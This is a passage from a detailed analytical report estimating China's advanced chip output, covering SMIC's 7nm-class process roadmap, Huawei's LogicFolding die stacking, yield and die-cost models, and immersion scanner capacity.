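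N+5 would need a different kind of change, such as supplying power from the back of the wafer, as Intel does on 18A. On N+3, the power lines at the top and bottom of each cell are 55 nanometres wide, more than twice the width of the signal wires. Moving them to the back would allow a cell height of 170 nanometres. With a gate pitch of 53 nanometres, density would reach 164 million transistors per square millimetre, 44% above N+3, and the M0 pitch could increase slightly, to about 34 nanometres. But SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, align patterns on its back to the transistors on its front, and build a second set of wiring there. Ahmad and Wagner doubt that the result could compete on cost with other firms' leading processes.

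Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to move to N+4 in late 2028 and SMIC to remain at the density of a 5nm process until at least the end of the decade, which would put N+5 after 2030. A reasonable central assumption for 2029 and 2030 is therefore 138 million transistors per square millimetre, with 113 million if N+4 fails or comes late and 164 million if N+5 arrives early. Before any effect on yield, a die of a given area would have 1.44 times the computing rate at the highest density as at the lowest. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's over the same period.

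### LogicFolding in a phone chip

Huawei's other route, LogicFolding, adds density without finer printing. It splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face through copper pads, a method called hybrid bonding. In the first product the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, only about twice the pitch of the chip's top wiring layer, so designers can treat the bond almost as another layer of wiring. Parts of a circuit that used to sit far apart can now sit one above the other. On a representative core, He reports about 30% less wire and fewer than half as many clock buffers, the amplifiers that pass the timing signal along.

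Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2 phone on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, about 54% more than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million, and a top clock speed nearly 13% higher.

The first version of He's paper, from May, also gave a 41% improvement in "power efficiency", which would mean 29% less power for the same work. The July version instead gives a 41% cut in power at equal performance, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. TechSoda reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which supports the later version. Switching power rises with the square of voltage, so that drop alone would save 33%. Shorter wires and fewer buffers could plausibly account for the rest. They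 also explain why the voltage could fall, because signals that travel a shorter distance can arrive on time at a lower voltage.

*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei claims a 66% saving for the neural processing unit, the most relevant block for AI. These comparisons are between whole chips, so they include any changes Huawei made to the design of each block.

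It is less clear how much logic Huawei has stacked. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the video channel Geekerwan examined the chip and found most of the execution units on the upper die, apparently made on N+3. The lower die, apparently made on the older N+2, holds cache memory and input-output circuits. Huawei split individual blocks between the two dies, placing each core's caches directly below the circuits that use them. But Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output. The phone chip is therefore good evidence that Huawei can bond two dies closely in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that it can stack two full layers of hot, active logic.

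### Density per package and density per wafer

Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in both layers but dividing by the area of only one. This measure makes sense for a phone, where space is short, but not for estimating output from a fixed number of wafers, because each folded chip uses two dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the size of each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro as 120.65 square millimetres, or 241 in total. The Kirin 9030 Pro used about 140. The newer chip therefore takes up 14% less space in the phone but uses 72% more silicon, although half of its silicon comes from an older process.

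The table converts Huawei's roadmap to the Bohr scale and then divides by the number of layers, assuming two throughout from 2026.

| Year | Huawei's figure | Bohr metric, per mm² of chip footprint | Bohr metric, per mm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | 114 |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 88 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 108 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 | 148 |

On this basis, the folded chip of 2026 has fewer transistors per square millimetre of silicon than the flat chip it replaced. LogicFolding can make each package more powerful and efficient, but it doesn't increase the number of transistors SMIC can produce from its wafers.

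By Huawei's formula, a full layer of N+3 on a full layer of N+2 would reach 280 million, so the 292 million planned for 2030 in the roadmap would require a denser process in at least one layer. Two full layers of N+4 would reach 374 million, and two of N+5 would reach 444 million. To reach 400 million in 2031, Huawei would need something close to N+5, a third layer, or EUV.

Huawei presents the 2031 figure as equivalent to a 1.4nm process, and Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) compares it with TSMC's plan to mass-produce 1.4nm chips in 2028. The equivalence applies only to density per footprint. Foundries that stack their own dies would also score higher by this method. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 accelerator, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target.

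### From phones to Ascend chips

A folded accelerator is much harder to make than a folded phone chip, partly because of heat. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend several hundred. ChinaXiv's *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026) lists a September paper in which Tingbo He argues that folding reduces heat, because moving data uses more energy than computing with it. Huawei's measurements support this for a phone running at unchanged performance. The folded core uses 41% less power in 62.5% of the original area, so its power density falls by 5.6%. But data-centre operators want speed. If an accelerator used all the power it saved to run faster, it would produce as much heat as before in 62.5% of the area, raising power density by 60%.

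Stacking dies also makes power delivery harder. Current reaches the Kirin's upper die through vertical copper connections in the lower one. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 of these connections for power and signals, and Bùi reports that the clearance around them takes up 8% of the lower die's usable area. An accelerator needs far more current, so it would probably lose more area.

Bonding also lowers yield. According to TechSoda, Huawei bonds whole wafers together, so it can't test the dies first and pair the good ones. A defect in either die ruins the pair. In an Epoch AI example where 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same calculation, about 12% of stacks made from dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work, before counting bonding failures.

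Huawei could avoid much of this loss by bonding individual dies that had already passed their tests. Sources disagree on whether it can buy the machines to do this. TechSoda describes them as under strict export controls, while Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Larger dies also warp more and are harder to align. He acknowledges further problems with dies of any size. Two wafers from different production batches differ more than two areas of the same wafer, which upsets the timing of signals that cross the bond, and design software can't yet treat several dies as one circuit.

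Huawei therefore plans to refine the method on several generations of phone chips before using it in AI accelerators. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* lists the Ascend 990, due around 2030, as the first folded accelerator. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process in 2028, about two years earlier. The Ascend 980, planned for 2029, will still have flat dies. Even if the 990 arrives on time, most accelerators Huawei makes in 2029 and 2030 will probably depend on the density SMIC can print in a single layer.

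## Estimating yield and the cost of a good die

SMIC publishes no yields for its 7nm-class processes, so forecasters have to estimate how many working chips its wafers produce. They have to use a general model of how defects ruin dies, then look for reports that narrow down the main unknown, the defect density.

### From defect density to good dies

Suppose fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D0 per square centimetre. A die of area A then receives A × D0 defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it receives none:

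**yield = exp(−A × D0)**

Doubling a die's area squares its yield. If 70% of small dies work, only 49% of dies twice the size will.

Epoch AI's example assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a phone chip with a die of 137 square millimetres. Those figures imply a defect density (D0) of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, a die of 800 square millimetres, near the largest a scanner can expose, would yield about 12%. The assumed 70% is for N+2, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9020, so using the same D0 for the Ascend 950 assumes that N+3 has the same defect density.

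The number of dies on a 300-millimetre wafer is approximately:

**dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)**

Here A is in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 665-square-millimetre die of the Ascend 910C, the formula gives 80. Morgan Stanley uses 78 for the same die, according to 莊, a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Sawing lines and an unusable rim could explain the difference.

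Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a particle has scratched the wafer. Several defects on one die do no more harm than one, so clustering leaves more dies untouched. The usual correction is the negative binomial formula:

**yield = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)**

A smaller α means tighter clusters, and when α is very large the result approaches the Poisson model's. Values of about 2 or 3 are common. The table assumes a 70% yield for the phone chip in both models, which gives a D0 of 0.26 in the Poisson column and 0.285 in the clustered one.

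| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield, Poisson | Good dies | Yield, clustered (α = 2) | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 41% | 58 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 26% | 21 |
| Largest possible | 800 | 64 | 12% | 8 | 22% | 14 |

Both Ascend chips use two dies, so by the Poisson estimates a wafer supplies enough working dies for 25 packages of the 950 or 7 of the 910C. Part of that difference arises because the 950's dies are smaller, so more fit on a wafer. But a wafer of these 400-square-millimetre dies also gives more than twice as much working silicon by area as a wafer of 910C dies.

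An error in the assumed yield of a phone chip grows when that assumption is used to estimate the yield of a large die. In 2023 Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year, "even with 50% yields". But the defect density they reported for SMIC in the same article, 0.14 per square centimetre, implies a yield of about 32% at that size, which lowers the total to about 7 million. At a defect density of 0.26, the total would be fewer than 3 million.

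### Where the published yields come from

The many published figures for SMIC's yields come from few original sources. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than one-third of TSMC's and that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more for 5nm and 7nm products. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* attributes the prices to three unnamed people connected to Chinese chip designers. Asia Times attributes the yield figure to "some experts" and adds an estimate from unnamed chip engineers that SMIC might reach yields of 50% at 7nm and 30% to 40% at 5nm.

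A year later, the same two figures reappeared for a different node. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* reported that Park Yoo-ak of Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker, expected SMIC's 5nm yield to be less than one-third of TSMC's and its price to be 50% higher. The "around 30%" in that article is just a third of TSMC's 90%. Wccftech repeated Kiwoom's estimate after a social media tipster posted it, and *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* (Lee and Li) also gave the ratio as one-third. The match suggests that all these figures go back to the Financial Times report of 2024, though Kiwoom may have had its own evidence.

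The best-known yield figure for Ascend chips also comes from a single report, published by the Financial Times in February 2025. It put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, and gave a target of 60%. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, and TechPowerUp (2025) all repeat the report. TechPowerUp attributes the target to two inside sources. Three months earlier, Reuters had put the 910C's yield at about 20%, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024). Either yield roughly doubled in a few months or the Reuters figure was already out of date.

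Morgan Stanley estimated a 30% yield for 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took the figure from part of a report shared on social media. The highest claim, 60% to 70% at 5nm, came from a leaker called Fixed Focus Digital. Wccftech reported that another tipster, citing a source in China, said the leaker had made it up.

| Date | Origin | Process and product | Claim | Dies or packages |
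|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Patel and colleagues, from contacts in China | N+2 | D0 of about 0.14 | Dies |
| Feb 2024 | Financial Times, unnamed sources | 7nm | Under one-third of TSMC's yield | Not stated |
| Feb 2024 | Asia Times, unnamed engineers | 7nm and 5nm | 50% and 30–40%, as possible yields | Not stated |
| Nov 2024 | Reuters | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Not stated |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times, unnamed sources | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Nearly 40% | Not stated |
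| Spring 2025 | Kiwoom Securities, forecast | 5nm | About 30% | Not stated |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, estimate | Ascend, 7nm | About 30% | Dies |
| 2025 | Fixed Focus Digital, disputed rumour | 5nm | 60–70% | Not stated |

None of these claims refers to N+3 by name, though the forecasts for "5nm" probably concern the process that became N+3.

### What the Ascend figures imply

Yield is a poor measure of a process unless the die size is known. If the Ascend figures are yields of 665-square-millimetre dies, the Poisson formula gives a defect density (D0) of 0.24 per square centimetre for a 20% yield, 0.18 for 30% and 0.14 for 40%. The last matches the figure Patel and colleagues heard in 2023. They put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that, which would give a 63% yield for a die of this size, close to Huawei's 60% target.

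Die size helps to explain why people have called SMIC's yields both good and poor. At a D0 of 0.14, about 83% of phone processors work but only 39% of 910C dies. In 2023 Patel and colleagues called N+2's yield good and dismissed claims of 10%. They cited clean-looking transistors in TechInsights' images and consistent performance across phones, which suggested that Huawei wasn't accepting marginal chips. In 2025 Patel and colleagues called yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large.

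The 40% may be a yield for finished 910Cs, including packaging losses, rather than for dies alone. Epoch AI puts those losses at 20%, which would make the die yield 50% and D0 about 0.10. TSMC also made many of the logic dies in 910Cs, so a yield for finished packages would partly reflect TSMC's process.

D0 also leaves out *parametric yield*, the share of defect-free dies that are fast and efficient enough to sell. A company can raise it by loosening its tests, but customers then get less consistent chips. Patel and colleagues cited a Qualcomm phone chip made by Samsung that varied by 10% or more between devices. They considered SMIC's parametric yield to be unknown and more important than its D0.

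### How Huawei can salvage more from each wafer

An AI die contains many copies of the same core, so Huawei can switch off a faulty one and sell the die with the rest working. If a die has 25 cores covering 70% of its area, and Huawei sells every die with 24 of them working, a die with a single defect is usable when the defect lies in a core. With a D0 of 0.26, the share of 400-square-millimetre dies that are usable rises from 35% to 61%. Each die's computing rate is 4% lower, but the total from each wafer is about two-thirds higher. The lower rate per die matters more when memory is scarce, because each stack of HBM is then used with a slower chip.

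The same rule would raise the yield of the 910C's die from 18% to 39%. The reported 40% could therefore mean either that the process has fairly few defects and only perfect dies were counted, or that it has many more defects and dies with disabled cores were counted too. A forecaster who starts from 40% and then raises it to allow for disabled cores may be counting the same dies twice.

Making dies smaller also helps. With a D0 of 0.26, dies of 200 square millimetres would yield 59%, and a wafer would give 80% more working silicon than with dies of 400 square millimetres. But the package would need four dies instead of two. Each die uses some area and power to communicate with the others, and each additional die adds another chance for assembly to fail. Epoch AI points out that a failed package wastes more as its contents become more valuable.

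Defect density normally falls as a fab processes more wafers and its engineers trace the causes of failures. If the Financial Times figures are die yields, D0 on N+2 fell by about 43% in a year. A similar drop from 0.26 would raise the Ascend 950's die yield from 35% to about 55%. This learning takes time and wastes many dies. Phone chips reduce the waste because hundreds of them work on each wafer even when D0 is high. Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC, as the customer whose phone chips bring a new process to maturity.

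Some of the learning has to start again with each new node, and progress may not be smooth. According to Tom's Hardware, the performance of the transistor layers degrades gradually as a process gets harder, but yield in the metal layers can collapse suddenly once alignment errors and other variation exceed what the design tolerates. The Poisson formula doesn't cover these failures, because a misaligned layer can spoil many dies at once. N+4 is particularly exposed to this kind of failure, since it would probably need more patterning passes on its metal layers.

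### The dispute over large dies on N+3

In March 2026, TechInsights argued against large dies on N+3, citing their size, the limits of DUV and the newness of the process, though it thought China might continue out of national pride. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay on N+3 for both the Ascend 950 and the 960.

The two positions are closer than they appear. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) acknowledged that smaller dies and advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. The Ascend 950 does use smaller dies, though each is still nearly three times the size of the Kirin 9030. The March argument is strong against a single 800 mm² die, but against a 400 mm² die it depends on a defect density that nobody outside SMIC and Huawei has reported.

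Production volumes don't reveal the yield either. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s across both versions, which would take some 2.7 million good dies if a fifth of packages fail in assembly. Patel and colleagues' 2025 baseline allocates at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month to Ascend. A yield of 8% would be enough with that many wafers, but Huawei would need about 31% with 5,000 a month. Huawei could therefore ship many chips even at a very low yield, as long as SMIC is willing to use enough wafers.

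A more useful test is whether N+3 gives more computing power per wafer than N+2. It is about 22% denser, so for dies of equal size the gain disappears once N+3 produces 18% fewer good ones. For a 400-square-millimetre die, that happens when D0 on N+3 is 0.05 higher than on N+2. If N+2 is at 0.14, N+3 would have to stay below 0.19. A phone chip can tolerate a gap nearly three times as large, which is a good reason to use phones first. (This comparison ignores any difference in power efficiency or in the number of wafers the scanners can finish.)

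Huawei might prefer N+3 for AI chips even above that threshold. While HBM is scarce, a faster package makes better use of each stack, so Huawei may accept wasting wafers. Choosing N+3 therefore doesn't prove that the node's yield is good.

For dies of about 400 square millimetres in 2029 and 2030, a yield of 50% (D0 of 0.17) is a defensible central assumption. This D0 lies between the defect densities implied by the reported N+2 yields of 20% and 40%. By then the newest Ascends will probably be on N+4, which will have had only a year or two to mature. A low case of 30% (D0 of 0.30) allows for a difficult transition, and a high case of 67% (D0 of 0.10) would bring SMIC near the level Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC in 2023. These figures exclude dies saved by disabling cores, and the assumed yields would have to be lower for larger dies.

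### What a good die costs

The cost of a working die follows from the wafer price:

**cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)**

SMIC doesn't publish prices for its advanced wafers, so this estimate applies the reported premium to an assumed TSMC price. Suppose TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7nm-class wafer and SMIC charges $15,000, at the top of the Financial Times range. With 50 good dies per wafer, an Ascend 950 die from SMIC would cost $300. At TSMC, with a D0 of 0.07, a wafer would hold 108 good dies at $93 each. SMIC's die would cost 3.2 times as much, more because of its lower yield than because of the price premium. For the 910C's larger die, the ratio is more than 5.

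This calculation applies the 40% to 50% premium to each wafer, which means Huawei pays for the bad dies. The reports refer to prices for "products", so the premium might instead apply to working chips. In that case the premium would already include the yield loss, and SMIC's die would cost only about $140.

The extra patterning passes explain only part of the premium. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making a 5nm-class process without EUV raises lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Because lithography is only about 30% of the total, the whole process would cost roughly 20% more before yield losses. The chip engineers quoted by Asia Times estimated that 5nm chips made with DUV cost up to several times as much as those made with EUV. Both estimates can be right if the engineers meant the cost of each working chip, which also depends on yield. If a wafer costs 20% more and has a third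 of the yield, each good die costs 3.6 times as much.

莊 gives much higher figures from Morgan Stanley: RMB 50,000 for a 910B, which has one die, and RMB 110,000 for a 910C. These make more sense as selling prices for finished accelerators, although the article calls them costs. They can't be the cost of the silicon, because a wafer with 78 dies and a 30% yield holds about 23 good ones and would have to cost more than RMB 1.1 million, or roughly $160,000.

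### Whether cost limits output

Even expensive logic dies are a small part of an accelerator's price. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. Two dies at $300 each come to 3% of that. If yield fell to 10%, the two dies would cost about $2,100 in total, or 11%. The memory probably costs more than the logic. Epoch AI uses a price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, which it calls very conservative. At that price, the chip's 144 gigabytes would cost $2,160.

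The Financial Times reported that the Ascend line first became profitable when yield reached nearly 40%. The earlier losses more likely came from development costs spread over few sales than from silicon costs, unless SMIC's wafers cost far more than $15,000. On the assumptions above, two 910C dies would have cost about $1,900 even at a 20% yield, well below Morgan Stanley's price of roughly $15,000.

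Several observers still expect costs to stop SMIC's progress. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites experts who think that cost, yield and die size make further advances with DUV unlikely to be economically viable. According to *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026), the chief executive of Zeiss doubts that multi-patterning with low yields can last. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, so it has a commercial interest in the question. These arguments are strongest for phone and computer chips that compete with TSMC's on price.

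AI chips face less of that competition. Liang and Li report that fifteen Chinese chipmakers want SMIC's 7nm capacity. Export controls limit what these chipmakers or their customers can buy elsewhere. James calls this a captive market. SMIC told customers in August 2026 to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices, after its quarterly profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. Ma reports that third-quarter profit rose 123.4% from a year earlier. SMIC can therefore afford to support N+3, though these profits come from all of its processes and don't show that N+3 itself makes money.

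The government can cover losses too. Patel and colleagues judged in 2023 that subsidies would make a 5nm-class process without EUV economical. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, was more sceptical and asked whether SMIC's 5nm effort was only a demonstration for the government, but he conceded, "If money is no object, then it might happen" (quoted by Tom's Hardware). Morgan Stanley had seen low yields as a reason to cut its forecasts for SMIC's AI revenue, but later saw state support as a reason for optimism. *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025) reports that the bank expects margins to improve as yields rise.

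Cost can still influence how SMIC divides its wafers. In 2025 Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave relatively few to Ascend because smaller phone processors made better business sense. At the 18% yield in Epoch AI's example, a wafer of 910C dies supplies 7 packages, worth about $105,000 at Morgan Stanley's price. The same wafer could hold 321 phone processors, which would be worth as much in total at $327 each, a plausible part of the price of an expensive phone. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies supplies 25 packages, worth $500,000 at Epoch AI's price. Phone processors would have to be worth more than $1,500 each to match that, so Huawei has a strong commercial reason to favour AI chips whenever it has the memory to finish them.

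Subsidies cannot easily replace the scanner time used on dies that fail. Doubling the wafer price would add about $600 to the cost of an Ascend 950DT, which buyers with few alternatives could absorb. Halving the yield would add the same $600 but also halve the number of working chips from each wafer, so SMIC would have to process twice as many wafers to produce the same number of chips.

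## How many advanced wafers China's scanners can print

SMIC's immersion scanners partly determine whether it can print enough wafers to make up for its low yields, because an advanced wafer passes through them dozens of times. China has imported hundreds of these scanners. Their number sets an upper limit on the country's 7nm-class output, but that limit is far above any estimate of actual production.

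### What one scanner can do

The number of wafers one scanner can support each month is:

**wafers per month = wafers per hour × productive hours per month ÷ immersion passes per wafer**

A pass is one trip through an immersion scanner. Coarser layers go through older, dry machines and don't count. At 250 wafers an hour and 584 productive hours a month, a scanner completes 146,000 passes, enough for about 4,300 wafers if each needs 34 passes.

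The rate of 250 wafers an hour is an assumption. It is below the 295 that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives for a newer model, because some layers need a stronger exposure or more careful alignment. The 584 hours are 80% of an average month. That is below the uptime of more than 97% that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives for that model, because a scanner that is ready to run still spends time waiting for wafers, printing test wafers and repeating exposures that fail inspection. At 295 wafers an hour for 97% of the month, the result would be about 6,100 wafers. At 200 an hour for 60% of the month, it would be about 2,600.

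The pass count is harder to support because SMIC doesn't publish one, so 34 is an assumption for N+2. The table shows one way to reach 34 using the patterning methods described earlier, and gives an equally rough count for N+3. Vias are the vertical connections between metal layers.

| Layers | Passes, N+2 | Passes, N+3 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 4 | 4 | None |
| Gates | 3 | 3 | None |
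| Contacts to the transistors | 4 | 5 | Contacts sit closer together |
| M0 | 3 | 4 | SAQP replaces double patterning |
| M1 to M3 | 8 | 9 | One more cut mask |
| Vias from M0 to M3 | 6 | 9 | Three masks per layer, up from two |
| M4 to M6 and their vias | 6 | 6 | None |
| Total | 34 | 40 | |

Only the change of method on M0 has measurements behind it. N+4 would probably move M2 to SAQP as well and tighten other layers, so 45 passes is a reasonable assumption for that node. These counts determine how many wafers each scanner supports and how many scanners a given output needs:

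| Passes per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month | Scanners for 80,000 wspm | Scanners for 600,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (N+2) | 4,294 | 19 | 140 |
| 40 (N+3) | 3,650 | 22 | 164 |
| 45 (N+4) | 3,244 | 25 | 185 |

Moving a line from N+2 to N+4 would therefore cut its wafer output by about a quarter if the number of scanners stayed the same. Because N+4 is denser, the line would still produce roughly as many transistors, not counting any change in yield.

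### The ASML fleet in China

ASML doesn't publish a count of its immersion scanners in China. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) cites an estimate of about 343 by early 2026. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, the type that SMIC can use for 7nm-class chips. Another 28 are newer models and about 45 are older. The estimate adds up imports over the years, so it includes scanners that fabs have retired, taken apart or never switched on.

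ASML's sales allow a rough check. The company sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. China's share of its system sales was 41% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If ASML sold roughly 130 immersion scanners each year and China's share of them matched its share of system sales, China received about 53 in 2024, 43 in 2025 and 26 in 2026. The true numbers may be higher because other countries also buy expensive EUV machines, so China's share of revenue probably understates its share of immersion scanners.

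AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts China's imports at about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If that figure covers only immersion models, adding 43 for 2025 gives 223. The other 120 or so would have had to arrive before 2021, which is plausible because ASML launched the NXT:1980 series in 2015. The much larger figure of 1,400 installed machines, which ASML's China president mentioned in 2023, includes measuring equipment and lithography machines of every kind, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023).

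If 300 of the 343 immersion scanners still work and each wafer needs 40 passes, they could print 1.1 million N+3 wafers a month, many times what SMIC makes. But most of them are used for other products. Memory makers and 28nm lines also need immersion scanners, and ASML's regional sales figures include deliveries to foreign-owned fabs in China.

The machines aren't fully interchangeable either. When ASML (2015) launched the NXT:1980Di, it gave an overlay of about 2 nanometres for layers printed on different machines, which is at the limit of what a 7nm-class process tolerates. A fab can align layers better by sending a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical passes, but the wafer may then have to wait while other scanners stand idle. The NXT:2100i has an overlay of 1.3 nanometres, and China has six of them by Huxiu's count.

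### Reconciling the capacity forecasts

Published figures for China's advanced capacity in the same year differ by a factor of two or more. Much of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

| Origin | Wafers per month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Sept 2025 | 45,000 by end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | Estimated capacity at 7nm and below, SMIC only |
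| Nikkei Asia, Feb 2026 | Under 20,000, rising to 100,000 in one to two years | Current output and a national target, several companies |
| Nikkei Asia, Feb 2026 | An additional 500,000 by 2030 | A national goal for capacity |
| UBS, early 2026 | 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | A national target for "advanced" fabs, perhaps including 22nm and 28nm |

The SemiAnalysis figures come from Patel and colleagues, who call them conservative. They leave out the fabs Huawei is building for itself.

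The 100,000 and 500,000 figures both originate in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Two people gave its reporters the nearer target of 100,000, but only one gave the 2030 goal of an "additional" 500,000, which implies a total of about 600,000. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* omits "additional" and gives half a million as the target. Nikkei Asia doubts that China can expand so fast under the export controls.

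Nikkei Asia's article doesn't state that its figures are monthly, but Tom's Hardware reads them that way, and Huawei's chip needs support that reading. At 20,000 advanced wafers a year, China could make fewer than 3 million Ascend 950 dies. Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies for its estimated 2026 output, which would leave almost no room for failed dies or phone chips.

Tom's Hardware also quotes the UBS note but probably misreads it. UBS put "capacity expansion" at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, and Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity. The figures are more likely yearly additions. China would then gain 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month over the two years, which is consistent with a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If the figures were totals, capacity would have to almost triple in 2027 alone to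 reach that target.

SemiAnalysis's 45,000 and Nikkei Asia's "less than 20,000" refer to nearly the same date, but SemiAnalysis estimates capacity while Nikkei Asia reports output. The figures may differ because SMIC has machines it can't yet use. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment. Some of those machines might therefore not form production lines that year. A 7nm-class line also needs machines for etching, deposition and inspection, many of which are covered by export controls. Finished lines are less likely to have stood idle, because many Chinese chip designers want 7nm capacity.

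Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers a month (in 300-millimetre equivalents) across all its processes in 2026. The rise from 45,000 to 60,000 in SemiAnalysis's figures would take up more than a third of that. China would have to add an average of at least 40,000 advanced wafers a month each year to go from under 20,000 to 100,000 in two years. That is as much as SMIC's entire expansion, so other companies would have to supply a large part of the increase.

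Nikkei Asia names several companies besides SMIC that might add to China's advanced wafer output. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has joined the effort with some technical help from Huawei. PengXinWei, a company linked to Huawei, runs pilot lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reporting that Huawei's own fabs could outproduce SMIC by 2026. But early that year Nikkei Asia described the Huawei-linked fabs as still preparing for production, so SemiAnalysis's SMIC-only figures remain the best starting point.

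Scanner numbers can't show which forecast is right. SMIC would need about 12 scanners to print 45,000 N+3 wafers a month, and China would need 27 to print 100,000. Even the 2030 goal of about 600,000 wafers a month would take 164 scanners, roughly half the fleet. But many of those scanners would have to come from memory makers, whose chips AI accelerators also need.

### The Yuliangsheng trial and Aishengna's production plan

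China also wants to build its own immersion scanners. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with SiCarrier, an equipment maker close to Huawei. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) says the machine can print 28nm-class chips and could reach 7nm through multi-patterning. Most of its parts are Chinese, but some are imported. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008, and said it could be used on production lines in 2027 at the earliest.

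On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). The next day, Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, which shares its address, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker.

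The evidence for this is thin. The Information relied on two sources and Reuters on one, and Aishengna has confirmed nothing. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's. The first units should go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT in 2026, for validation rather than volume production. Calling five machines "mass production" is therefore an overstatement, given that ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027.

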